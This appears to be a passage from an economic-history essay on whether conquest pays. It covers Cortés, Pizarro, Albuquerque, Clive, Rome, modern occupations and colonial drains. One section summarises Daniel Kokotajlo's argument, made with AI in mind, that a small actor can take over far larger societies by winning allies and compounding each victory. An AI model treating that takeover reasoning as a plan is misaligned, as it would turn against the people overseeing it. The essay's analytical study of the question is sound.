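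Growth may also have mattered only because the players were strong at different times. In the growing version, the established player could gain 2,100 tokens by challenging in the first period but would lose 9,600 if the rising player challenged in the last. In the shrinking version, the corresponding figures were 6,300 and 3,200. A player who hoped the rival would return a favor therefore had much more reason to hold back in the growing version. Jiang and colleagues explain the results partly by this kind of reciprocity. A player who expected to stay strong forever would not have this reason to hold back.

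The students also had no influence on the growth. When they fought, they lost part of the current pie, but the next one was as large as it would have been if they had not fought. In a real economy, an army that burns seed and machinery also reduces later harvests. The winners could not use their gains to become stronger, because each player's strength followed a fixed schedule. The same was true of the attackers in Reddmann and colleagues' experiment, who started every round with 20 units however much they had taken before.

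An experiment testing whether taking can outpace growth would have to let players invest what they take in weapons or in production, and let total output depend on those choices. It would also have to last much longer than the existing experiments. With the constant 3-point lead described earlier, a player would need about 130 rounds to get from 1 percent of all wealth to half. Reddmann and colleagues' pairs played 60 rounds, and Akerlof and colleagues' groups played 30.

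## Conquests by small forces: Mexico, Peru, the Indian Ocean and Bengal

Unlike the players in most of the laboratory experiments, a conqueror can feed an army from captured granaries and recruit soldiers from the people he has just defeated. Small European forces did this in the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries and brought down states with millions of inhabitants. Their victories are probably the best evidence that an actor who starts with very little can take a great deal, though most of the wealth soon passed to other people.

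### Four conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, in defiance of the Spanish governor of Cuba. He allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, entered the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan as a guest and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of his army or less. This army took the city after a long siege.

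Francisco Pizarro used a similar plan in Peru. Lockhart (1972), in *The Men of Cajamarca*, counted 168 Spaniards at Cajamarca, where Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas*, which draws on a history by Kim MacQuarrie, puts the empire's population at 8 to 10 million, of whom only about 100,000 were ethnic Incas. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother when he walked into Pizarro's ambush with unarmed attendants. His generals obeyed the orders he gave from captivity while Pizarro collected a ransom. Pizarro then executed him and took the capital, Cusco, with the help of Inca factions and subject peoples. Inca resistance in the mountains lasted until 1572.

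In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. These ports gave Portugal a hold on some of the world's richest trade routes. The Portuguese sold passes to Asian merchants and attacked ships that sailed without one.

Bengal fell to a private firm, the English East India Company. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive faced an army of about 50,000 at Plassey. He had already made a deal with one of that army's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle and became the new nawab, or ruler.

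| Conquest | Invading force | Population of the target | Important local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | About 6 million | Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs |
| Peru, 1532–33 | 168 at first | 8 to 10 million | Inca factions and subject peoples |
| Malacca, 1511 | About 1,200 | Perhaps 100,000 | Foreign merchants in the port |
| Bengal, 1757 | About 3,000, mostly Indian soldiers | 20 to 30 million | Mir Jafar and Bengal's leading bankers |

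### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used the cases of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean to argue, with AI in mind, that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world without overwhelming advantages. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he objected to a simple model in which a new AI system would need more strength than the rest of the world combined to take over.

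The three conquerors had a tiny fraction of their victims' resources and knew little about the places they invaded. They also fought their own side. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and he recruited the survivors. The conquerors' equipment was better than their enemies', but not enough to make them invincible. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men gave up metal armor for Aztec cloth armor because it was more comfortable and almost as protective.

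Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Europeans must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered several Caribbean islands, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. Before sailing, Pizarro even questioned Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

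In his account, conquest mostly consists of persuading people to obey, and people tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would number 128,000 after eight victories, about the size of the army that took Tenochtitlan.

This is an extreme case of cumulativity, and it explains how a side could win from a position that would be hopeless in Hirshleifer's two-sided model. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk compared the process to an epidemic and suggested that, once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend more on how much there is to take than on how large the advantage was.

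### Disease, allies and divisions

Most of the deaths in Mexico and Peru came after the conquests, which counts against the reply from many readers that smallpox had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. *The Fruits of El Dorado* (Abad and Palma, 2021) puts the eventual loss of population at between a third and nine tenths. Smallpox reached central Mexico only in 1520, when Cortés had already held Moctezuma hostage for months, and it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

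Kokotajlo also argues that disease could not have closed the gap in numbers, because even if nine tenths of the people had died beforehand, each empire would still have had more than a thousand inhabitants for every invader. His critics answered that when a state loses most of its people, it also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than its population.

He later read William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of both conquests and reported the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He put Cortés's chance of winning without disease above 10 percent, and possibly above 50 percent. This range is very wide, and a single old narrative history is weak evidence for it.

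Disease probably mattered more in Peru, where it killed the old emperor and his chosen heir and so set off the civil war. Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War* describes how one son, Huascar, held the royal title and the capital while most of the royal army stayed with Atahualpa in the north. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common, so an ambitious invader need not wait long for one. That is a fair point, but it supports only the more modest claim that a small force can sometimes take over a state that is already breaking up.

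A critic in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, drawing on the historians Matthew Restall and J. C. Sharman, argues that Cortés and Pizarro helped local peoples overthrow two young and unpopular empires, and did not conquer Mexico and Peru in the usual sense. The critic adds that most of the population remained outside direct Spanish control for generations. Kokotajlo answers that, by this standard, Alexander the Great did not conquer Persia either. He thinks the decisive moment is when the victims lose their last realistic chance to expel the invader.

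His answer is reasonable for political control, but allies make it harder to take a large share of the wealth, because a conqueror has to reward or betray them. The Spanish did some of both, and the Tlaxcalans kept a favored status under Spanish rule.

The same critic points out that the Spanish had much less success against the Maya, who had no central government. In a centralized state, an invader could capture an emperor, a capital and a working tribute system, but where every town had its own ruler, capturing one brought control of only that town. Quarrels within a centralized state therefore seem to help an invader much more than fragmentation does.

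Afonso is important to Kokotajlo's case because disease gave the Portuguese no advantage in Asia. But Afonso took ports and did not take over the societies inland, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. Portuguese warships were also better than almost anything else in the region, and a fleet that controls the sea can starve an island garrison. Bengal supports Kokotajlo's case better, because disease did not weaken the nawab's army and the Company ended up taxing the whole province.

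### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo argued that his cases were not unusual, since the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca empires, and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. When a listener asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Other failures are more useful for understanding why some conquests succeeded.

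In 1517 Maya warriors killed about half of the 110 men whom Francisco Hernández de Córdoba brought to Yucatán. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men. Only four of those who marched inland reached Mexico, eight years later. Pizarro's first expedition, with 84 men, stalled on the coast of Colombia, and most of the men on his second went home.

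Hernando de Soto is the hardest case for an explanation based on experience. He was one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and came home rich. In 1539 he led about 600 men and more than 200 horses into what is now the southeastern United States. The expedition conquered nothing. De Soto died there three years later, and about half his men eventually got out. He had steel, horses and experience, but he found no empire whose ruler he could seize.

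In Asia, Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to rival merchants. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese near Canton in 1521 and 1522. The East India Company attacked the Mughal Empire in 1686, about 70 years before Plassey, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

Competition between would-be conquerors also makes reckless attempts more common. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that Cortés attacked before he could be confident of winning because another Spaniard might have got there first. If 40 such expeditions each had a 1-in-20 chance of bringing down an empire, two would succeed on average, and the successes would become famous. Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are occasionally possible would still be true, but we cannot tell from the famous cases alone how likely the next attempt is to succeed, or how much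 the winners owed to skill rather than luck.

### Who got the gold

Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Jerez, recorded that Atahualpa's ransom was 1,326,539 pesos of gold and a large amount of silver. The Crown took a fifth, although the king had left Pizarro to finance the expedition himself. According to Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru*, Pizarro received 57,222 pesos and Atahualpa's golden throne, worth another 25,000. His total was about 6 percent of the gold, less than a third of the Crown's share. His brother Hernando received 31,080 pesos and De Soto 17,740. *An Account of the Conquest of Peru*, by the eyewitness Sancho, records that Hernando left for Spain with 100,000 pesos of gold and 5,000 marks of silver for the king.

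Pizarro and his relatives also obtained several *encomiendas*, grants that entitled a settler to tribute and labor from thousands of native people. But Pizarro had given his business partner, Diego de Almagro, much less than Almagro expected. The two sides went to war, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541. When the Crown tried to limit the encomiendas, Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt, and royal forces executed him in 1548. Abad and Palma write that the Crown eventually abolished the system, partly because its holders had come to threaten royal power.

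Silver mining later yielded far more wealth than the first plunder. Spanish America produced between 85,000 and 150,000 metric tons of silver from 1500 to 1800. The Crown left the mining to private entrepreneurs and taxed their output at up to 20 percent. Abad and Palma conclude that local elites in the Americas gained more from mining than the Crown did.

The Crown's part still averaged about a fifth of the empire's revenue. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, put the peak at 29 percent in 1587–89. But early modern governments collected only a small part of national output. Abad and Palma cite an estimate that Spanish public spending in the sixteenth century averaged about 2.7 percent of output, and a fifth of that would be about 0.5 percent of output. Drelichman and Voth give a much higher figure for Castile, the largest Spanish kingdom,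 where taxes took perhaps 9 percent of output by 1600. Even at that tax rate, silver at its peak would have given the king only about 2.6 percent of Castile's output.

### American silver and Spain's decline

The king borrowed against this income, which let him spend much more. Drelichman and Voth explain that bankers lent to Philip II because regular silver shipments made him likely to repay at least part of the money. By 1598 his long-term debt was seven times his yearly revenue, a level no other ruler of the time could approach.

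The loans let Philip start wars without first asking the Cortes, Castile's parliament, for taxes. In 1575 he suspended payments to his bankers and asked the Cortes to triple the main sales tax. During the negotiations, his unpaid soldiers in the Low Countries sacked the loyal city of Antwerp, which spread the revolt they were supposed to suppress. The Cortes then doubled the tax and got almost no control over spending in return. A decade later, Philip spent about a year's revenue on the Armada that failed to invade England.

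Philip II may have defaulted because he was temporarily short of cash, rather than because he had borrowed more than his empire could afford. Drelichman and Voth argue this in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, which reconstructs Castile's accounts from 1566 to 1596 and finds large and growing surpluses before interest. If they are right, Spain's later decline needs an explanation other than bankruptcy.

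*American treasure and the decline of Spain* (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos, 2022) estimates the effect of silver on growth by comparing Spain with an artificial "Spain", built from data for England, France, Italy and Sweden, that closely matched the real one before 1500. Real Spain's output per person was almost 40 percent higher than the artificial one's by 1600, and 40 percent lower by 1750. These were the extremes. On average, it was about 12 percent higher from 1550 to 1600 and 17 percent lower from 1650 to 1750.

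American silver reached the other countries too, usually through Spain. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of receiving the silver first, and cannot show how Spain would have done if nobody had found any. England also makes up 73 percent of the artificial Spain for output per person, so part of the later gap may reflect England's unusual success rather than the effect of silver on Spain. Portugal followed a similar path after it found gold in Brazil. *The Cross of Gold* (Kedrosky and Palma, 2025) estimates that Portugal's output per person in 1800 was 40 percent lower than it would have been without the gold.

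Charotti and colleagues give both an economic and a political explanation. Silver raised Spanish prices sooner and further than prices elsewhere, which made Spanish cloth expensive abroad and foreign cloth cheap in Spain, an effect economists call Dutch disease. Wool exports through Santander, for example, fell from 17,000 sacks a year to 605 in about half a century. Silver also freed the king from bargaining with his parliament, while merchants and nobles competed for privileges instead of investing in production. This resembles the response to a windfall in Lane and Tornell's model.

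Other economists, including Daron Acemoglu, blame Spain's decline on institutions that were already weaker than those of England and the Netherlands. Charotti and colleagues reply that Castile's parliament met about as often as England's until the seventeenth century, and that the Spanish and Portuguese crowns borrowed more cheaply than the English one. Others emphasize Catholic intolerance or poorly connected regional markets. *The Rise and Fall of Spain 1270-1850* starts with the Black Death, which damaged an economy with plentiful land and few people, and attributes later stagnation partly to falling wool exports and the effects of silver. Silver probably caused at least part of the decline, though the evidence does not show how much.

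On any of these accounts, the Spanish found it easier to take silver than to keep it. They spent it on foreign goods and on armies abroad, and merchants shipped much of it on to China. England had conquered none of the mines, but Abad and Palma conclude that it gained the most in Europe, along with the Netherlands, because a larger supply of coins made trade easier and taxes simpler to collect.

### A company with a tax base

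After Plassey, the new nawab agreed to pay the East India Company about £2.5 million, and Clive received £234,000 for himself. Clive also obtained about £27,000 a year from the rent the Company owed on its land around Calcutta. A parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in gifts to Company officials in Bengal between 1757 and 1765. An annual dividend of 6 percent on £3.2 million of stock paid the Company's owners only about £1.7 million over the same nine years.

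In 1765, after another Company victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighboring provinces. In return, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive told the directors to expect a net profit of about £1.65 million a year, but the accounts the House of Commons examined in 1773 fell short of his forecast.

| Year | Taxes collected | Left after payments and costs in India |
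|---|---|---|
| 1765–66 | £2.26 million | £0.47 million |
| 1766–67 | £3.81 million | £1.25 million |
| 1767–68 | £3.61 million | £0.87 million |
| 1768–69 | £3.79 million | £0.83 million |
| 1769–70 | £3.34 million | £0.34 million |
| 1770–71 | £3.33 million | £0.28 million |

Over the six years, the Company collected £20.1 million. About 35 percent went to the emperor, the nawab and the costs of collection, and another 45 percent went to the army, administration and buildings. The Company used most of the remaining £4 million or so to buy Indian goods for sale in London.

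A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that it had killed at least a third of the population, though some historians think this is too high. He admitted that the Company had kept up its tax collections by force. A taker who expected to collect from future harvests would have had reason to let the survivors recover. But most Company officials hoped to go home rich within a few years, which gave them the incentives of Olson's roving bandits even though their employer intended to stay.

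Shareholders and politicians in London also claimed part of the expected profits. The shareholders raised their dividend from 6 to 10 percent in 1766 and to 12.5 percent by 1771, which cost about £208,000 more a year. From 1767 the government demanded £400,000 a year, almost twice the shareholders' gain.

Meanwhile, officials who wanted to send their fortunes home paid money into the Company's treasury in Calcutta and received bills that the Company had to pay in London. Adam Smith put these bills at more than £1.2 million. The Company also had warehouses full of unsold tea. When a banking crisis hit London in June 1772, it could not borrow enough to meet its debts and had to ask the government for help, seven years after it had gained the right to collect the taxes of one of the richest provinces in Asia.

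Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773, limited its dividend to 6 percent until it repaid the loan, and began to regulate its rule in Bengal. In 1784 a new law put the Company's political decisions under a government board. The Company went on conquering, since Indian taxes could pay for more soldiers. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men. But its shareholders gained little from this growth, and their dividend never again exceeded 10.5 percent.

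Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and all its remaining trade in 1833. The shareholders kept their 10.5 percent dividend, which Indian taxpayers now had to fund. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territories and army, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874.

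## What occupiers and empires extracted

Taxes from Bengal paid for the armies that conquered much of the rest of India, but the East India Company's shareholders gained little. Other empires also kept accounts, or left enough records for historians to reconstruct them. These accounts show what share of a conquered economy a ruler could take, whether the proceeds paid for more conquest, and who at home benefited.

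### Rome

In 167 BCE a Roman general brought home so much treasure from Macedon that the state stopped collecting its direct tax from citizens in Italy. Conquered provinces also paid taxes every year, which helped fund further wars. According to Plutarch, the general Pompey claimed on placards in his triumph of 61 BCE that his eastern conquests had raised Rome's yearly revenue from 50 million to 85 million drachmas. Pompey had good reason to exaggerate, but the provinces he added were rich.

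*Annexation or Conquest?* (Grossman and Mendoza, 2002) offers a model that helps explain why money from one conquest makes the next one easier. Suppose a country is worth 100 to its own rulers and 150 to Rome, and each unit spent on legions is twice as effective as one spent on defense. If Rome sends legions costing 50, the rulers cannot gain by resisting, so they surrender and Rome is 100 better off. If Rome can raise only 20, the rulers spend about 23 on defense. Rome then has about a 63 percent chance of winning, and its expected gain falls to 75.

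Grossman and Mendoza think this fits the historical pattern. Early Rome fought bloody wars against its Latin and Etruscan neighbors, but in the third and second centuries BCE many Italian and Greek states submitted without a battle. Grossman and Mendoza attribute the change partly to a standing army of professional soldiers, although most historians date such an army later.

In their model, the fixed cost of a campaign also limits how far an empire will expand. If every campaign costs 20, Rome still gains 80 from the country in the example. But it would lose 10 by invading a country a tenth as valuable, and would do better to buy its rulers' friendship. In later centuries Rome did rely heavily on client states along its northern and eastern frontiers.

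When expansion slowed, plunder dwindled but the army still had to be paid. In 6 CE the emperor Augustus introduced a 5 percent inheritance tax on citizens to fund bonuses for retiring soldiers, which generals had often paid out of plunder and confiscated land. The conquest of Dacia, in modern Romania, yielded the last great haul of treasure in 106. Later emperors stretched their revenue by putting less silver in the coins. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus, about half silver by 200 and less than 5 percent silver by 270. The end of plunder was only one cause of this decline, since plague, civil war and invasions also strained the budget. Ordinary taxation still supported the empire for centuries after it stopped growing.

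### Five modern occupations

The political scientist Peter Liberman measured the cumulativity of conquest by dividing the share of output a state can extract from conquered territory by the share it draws from its own. If a state devotes 40 percent of its own output to war but can extract only 20 percent of a conquered country's, cumulativity is 50 percent. Conquering a country with an economy half the size of its own would then increase the state's resources for war by a quarter.

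In *The Spoils of Conquest*, Liberman (1993) argued that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and compel a defeated industrial society to collaborate. Many scholars had assumed that conquering a modern society was no longer profitable, because a nationalistic population would strike, sabotage factories and support rebels. On Liberman's view, industrialization makes a society richer and also easier to coerce. An occupier can withhold coal from a factory that refuses its orders, or food from striking workers, who can't feed themselves as peasants can.

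Liberman tested the argument in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), a study of five occupations. During the First World War, Germany imposed levies on occupied Belgium, dismantled factories and deported about 120,000 workers, but gained little. France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in January 1923 to collect reparations in coal. The German government paid miners and railway workers to stop working, and deliveries collapsed. After the government gave up this policy in September, mine owners agreed to supply coal and the occupation became profitable. Liberman argued that the occupiers failed in Belgium, and at first in the Ruhr, because they were not ruthless enough.

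Japan combined coercion with investment. By the mid-1930s Korea was shipping about half of its rice crop to Japan, while Japanese firms built railways, mines and factories in Korea and Manchuria. Such projects take a long time to repay their cost, and Japan lost its empire in 1945.

Nazi Germany extracted far more from Western Europe. Liberman concluded from all five cases that a conquered country is worth, by a conservative estimate, half as much as a committed ally. This estimate covers only the value of holding an industrial country, not the cost of the invasion, foreign sanctions or retaliation by other states. He accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once these are included.

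Brooks (1999) pointed out in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that the choice of cases probably makes even this estimate too high. Liberman's sample includes only countries that an invader defeated and controlled well enough to attempt extraction. France fell in six weeks in 1940 and was then fairly easy to occupy. Britain might have resisted an occupation as stubbornly as it resisted invasion, but it isn't in the sample because it was never occupied.

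Brooks also thinks the Soviet case counts against Liberman. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but much less from its other satellites. Later it sold them cheap fuel and raw materials. In 1988 a report put the subsidy at $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet premier. A study by the research organization RAND estimated that the empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980, and that almost two thirds of this went to Eastern Europe.

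Liberman replied that the satellites spent more on their own armies than they received in subsidies, so the Soviet Union still gained overall. That would be a good argument if the armies had been dependable, but Soviet troops had crushed uprisings or reforms in several of these countries, and it is doubtful that the East German army would have fought West Germans.

### What Germany took from France

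The armistice of 1940 required France to pay for its own occupation. Germany set the charge at 400 million francs a day, far more than its troops there cost, and fixed an exchange rate that overvalued its currency by at least half. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares the payments with French output.

| Year | Payments, billions of francs | Share of French output |
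|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total was 111 percent of France's output in 1939. Germany's reparations after the First World War came to 83 percent of one year's output, and Germany borrowed more abroad than it paid. The French total leaves out goods that the Germans seized, which the historian Alan Milward valued at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices. About a third of this was military equipment.

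Germany needed few officials to collect the money, because the French government in Vichy collected it. Vichy covered 30 percent of the payments with taxes, 36 percent with borrowing and 34 percent by creating money. A French finance official later remarked that the Germans had paid properly for everything, but with money they had stolen from the French. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Vichy handed over more money and workers than the armistice required, in the hope of a better position in a German-led Europe.

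According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Occhino and colleagues concluded that the payments were probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact. Germany treated the conquered Slavic countries more brutally, but this did not always bring in more. Harrison notes in *Capitalism at War* (2011) that the Axis powers starved occupied territories to feed their own people, with disappointing results. Peasants who expect to lose their grain can stop supplying the towns and grow only what they eat.

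Milward estimated that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equaled 40 percent of what it raised from its own taxpayers, and that 42 percent of this came from France. France therefore contributed about a sixth as much as German taxpayers did. Its share of German war spending was smaller, because Germany also borrowed heavily. If German taxes covered half of all spending, for example, France paid for about 8 percent and the occupied countries together paid for 20 percent.

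The French figures also allow a rough check on Liberman's estimate. France's annual payments averaged a little over a quarter of its prewar output during the four years of occupation. Harrison estimates that Germany's own mobilization peaked at 60 or even 70 percent of national income, and it was lower early in the war. Cumulativity was therefore somewhere near one half, even though the defeated government cooperated.

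If wealth is again five times yearly output, taking 37 percent of output each year is a seizure rate of about 7 percent of wealth. An actor that kept what it took at that rate could hold most of an economy's wealth within a generation. Germany kept nearly none of what it took, because it spent the money on a war that it lost.

### Can an occupier still profit from a modern economy?

Liberman's best cases were economies based on coal, steel and grain. Brooks argues that changes in how advanced countries produce things have since made them less profitable to conquer, even if nobody resists.

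Skilled people can flee a conqueror. Brooks concedes that few would escape an invader that moved fast and closed the borders, but those with the most valuable skills often find it easiest to get out. A conqueror also can't ship an engineering team's knowledge home as it could grain or a lathe, and modern machines may be of little use without the people trained to run them.

Occupation also discourages innovation. New products need investors who will risk money for years, and an occupier can't credibly promise not to confiscate the returns, because no court or electorate in the conquered country can enforce that promise. The occupier could invest its own money there, but only by diverting it from projects at home. Many firms have also found that employees innovate more when managers supervise them less, and light supervision is hard to combine with a police state.

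Dispersed production also makes extraction harder. A company may design a product in one country, make its parts in several others and assemble it somewhere else. An invader that captures one of these sites gets only part of a supply chain, and the firms that control the rest can refuse to deal with it.

Other scholars had argued that occupiers would have to ban the computers and open communications that a modern economy depends on. Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and computerized records help the police at least as much as the resistance. This is a good answer to the claim that modern populations are ungovernable, but it doesn't answer Brooks, whose argument works even if the whole population obeys.

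Brooks's case rests on reasoning, because nobody has conquered and exploited a country at the technological frontier since 1945. He claims only that his arguments are strong in combination. They apply much less to oil fields and farmland, but they matter more the longer an occupation lasts. If a conquered economy would have grown by 3 percent a year and instead stagnates, after 25 years it is less than half the size it would have been, and the conqueror's tribute has fallen relative to the rest of the world's output by a similar proportion.

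By 2025, Russia occupied about a fifth of Ukraine, including rich farmland and mineral deposits. Analysts at NASA Harvest, a satellite-monitoring program, estimated that farmers there gathered almost 6 million tons of wheat in 2022, worth at least $1 billion. Industrial assets have brought in less. Fighting wrecked the huge Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol. Russian troops captured Europe's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia, in March 2022, and three years later all six of its reactors were still shut down.

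Russia's 2025 budget assigned 13.5 trillion rubles to defense, which is well over $100 billion and more than 6 percent of the country's output. Moscow also subsidizes the occupied regions and pays to rebuild towns that its army destroyed. Liberman would leave the military costs out of his accounting, and the land could yield income for decades. So far, though, the occupation has reduced the resources Russia has for further conquest.

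### Whether colonies paid

Colonial rulers usually had much longer to extract wealth than wartime occupiers. In 1830 the Dutch introduced the Cultivation System in Java. It made villages grow coffee, sugar or indigo for export on part of their land, or supply labor instead. The government paid low fixed prices for the crops and sold them in Europe. In the 1850s the profits supplied about a third of the Dutch state's revenue. Dutch taxpayers and the trading company that shipped the crops benefited, while many Javanese villages went hungry in the 1840s. From 1873 a long war to conquer Aceh, in northern Sumatra, used up the surplus.

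A colony can cost a government money and still make some of its citizens rich. The economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback found that investors often did well from the British Empire between 1860 and 1912, especially in the early decades, while British taxpayers paid heavily for its defense. The empire therefore transferred some money from taxpayers to shareholders. France seems to have spent little on its West African colonies. The economist Élise Huillery estimated that they took about 0.3 percent of French public spending, because taxes on Africans covered most of the expense of ruling them.

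The slave colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was probably the most extreme case. French plantation owners took about 70 percent of its output in the decades before the slave revolt of 1791. After Haiti won its independence, France forced it in 1825 to promise the former owners compensation equal to three years of its output. *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (Nievas and Piketty, 2025) counts such tributes together with regular payments from India and Indonesia in a database of trade and financial flows since 1800.

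Nievas and Piketty find that Europe's foreign wealth, meaning what Europeans owned abroad minus what they owed, rose from very little in 1800 to about 70 percent of Europe's output in 1914. This is puzzling because Europe imported more than it exported throughout the period, and a country that does so normally sells assets or borrows. They break down Britain's position as follows.

| Source of British foreign wealth, 1800–1914 | Total as a share of output in 1914 |
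|---|---|
| Trade in goods | −268% |
| Shipping, insurance and other services | +118% |
| Income from foreign investments | +299% |
| Transfers, mostly from colonies | +42% |

The transfers mattered more than their size suggests because they came early and Britain could invest them at compound interest, as in Keynes's calculation about Drake's treasure. From 1800 to 1840 they brought Britain slightly more than its foreign investments did. Nievas and Piketty simulate a history without any transfers and find that Europe would have been deeply in debt by 1914, mostly to South and Southeast Asia.

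The simulation assumes that Europeans would have kept buying as much and borrowed to pay for it. They would probably have bought less, so the simulation exaggerates how far the positions would have reversed. The figures for non-European countries before about 1880 rely partly on assumptions, and Nievas and Piketty acknowledge that they can't always separate tribute from profits or payments for services.

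A 20 percent increase in raw material prices would have changed the outcome even more than abolishing the transfers. Nievas and Piketty point out that such an increase is less than the value of the unpaid forced labor that went into cotton and other commodities. Much of the extraction may therefore have come through underpriced goods, which the accounts don't record as tribute. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Uneven Development Without Social Relations* objects that their approach treats exploitation too much as a problem of badly managed markets and neglects the social relations behind it.

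For the question of dominance, the most useful figure is the total. In 1914 the net foreign wealth of Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands equaled about 34 percent of a year's world output, the largest such position on record. If the world's wealth was four or five times its output, this was only about 7 to 9 percent of all wealth, divided among four rivals. (It excludes what Europeans owned at home, and the colonies themselves, which Nievas and Piketty treat as territory under government control and not as assets.)

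### The drain from India

In 1867 the Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji began a campaign against what became known as the "drain of wealth" from India to Britain. Estimates of the drain still differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

*The Drain of Wealth*, by Patnaik and Patnaik, argues that the East India Company bought its exports with taxes collected from the people who produced them. If a peasant paid 100 in tax and the Company spent 50 of it on his cloth and rice, he appeared to receive a normal price but was being paid with his own money. Patnaik and Patnaik therefore measure the drain by how much more Britain imported from its colonies than it exported to them.

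In *Did the British loot India?*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy answers that the artisans were paid, so only the profits the Company sent home could count as a drain. He argues that later payments to Britain mostly bought something useful, such as loans at low London interest rates or officials' services. He also doubts that money kept in India would have been invested productively, because the Indian princes who ruled about half the country did not invest more than the British did.

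Roy's measure leaves out a possible loss to villagers. If they got little or nothing back for their taxes, the Company took wealth from them, even when it passed some of the money on to weavers. Patnaik and Patnaik's measure is probably too high, because an import surplus can also include genuine payments for shipping and loans.

*Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco 2021) uses the East India Company's budgets to estimate how much was extracted from India. The Company had run up debts to pay for Indian goods, and in 1833 Parliament made Indian taxpayers responsible for them. Nogues-Marco started from an estimate of these commercial debts in 1815 and used the yearly budget deficits to separate them from the debts of the government in India. Her total leaves out corruption, which the budgets did not record.

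| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patnaik and Patnaik | Britain's import surplus from colonies in Asia and the West Indies, 1801–21 | 5.3 to 6.1% of British output a year |
| Nogues-Marco | Accumulated debt for exports that Britain never paid for, by 1858 | 13% of one year's Indian output |
| Roy | Profits sent home from textiles bought with taxes, about 1765–72 | About £28,000 a year |
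| Roy | Payments to Britain from the Indian government's budget under colonial rule | Rarely above 1% of Indian income a year |

The best-known figure is much larger, at $45 trillion, or about 15 times Britain's output in 2018. According to Al Jazeera's *How Britain stole $45 trillion from India*, the economist Utsa Patnaik estimated the drain in four periods between 1765 and 1938, then added interest at about 5 percent a year up to the present. Most of the total is interest. A pound taken in 1850 grows to about £3,600 by 2018 at 5 percent, but only to about £140 at 3 percent. Roy (2025), in *The Raj extracted $65 trillion from us*, similarly criticizes the weak assumptions behind an even larger total, which the charity Oxfam published for 1765 to 1900.

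These figures exclude what the Company spent inside India on conquering more of it. Nogues-Marco found that between 1788 and 1858 nearly 70 percent of the Company's spending there went to the army and about 3 percent to public works such as roads and canals. A British writer of the time boasted that the wars in India had not cost Britain "a single farthing". The conquests therefore did a great deal to fund further conquest, even if the amount that reached Britain was modest.

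### Coalitions against conquerors

Cumulativity also affects how much time a conqueror's remaining opponents have to unite. Suppose a state with an economy of 100 faces ten neighbors with economies of 50 each, and every conquest adds half of the victim's economy to its strength. After five conquests it controls 350 of the total of 600, or 58 percent, but its strength is only 225, while the five surviving neighbors have 250 between them. It could still lose to a coalition. With full cumulativity, it would have matched the survivors after four conquests.

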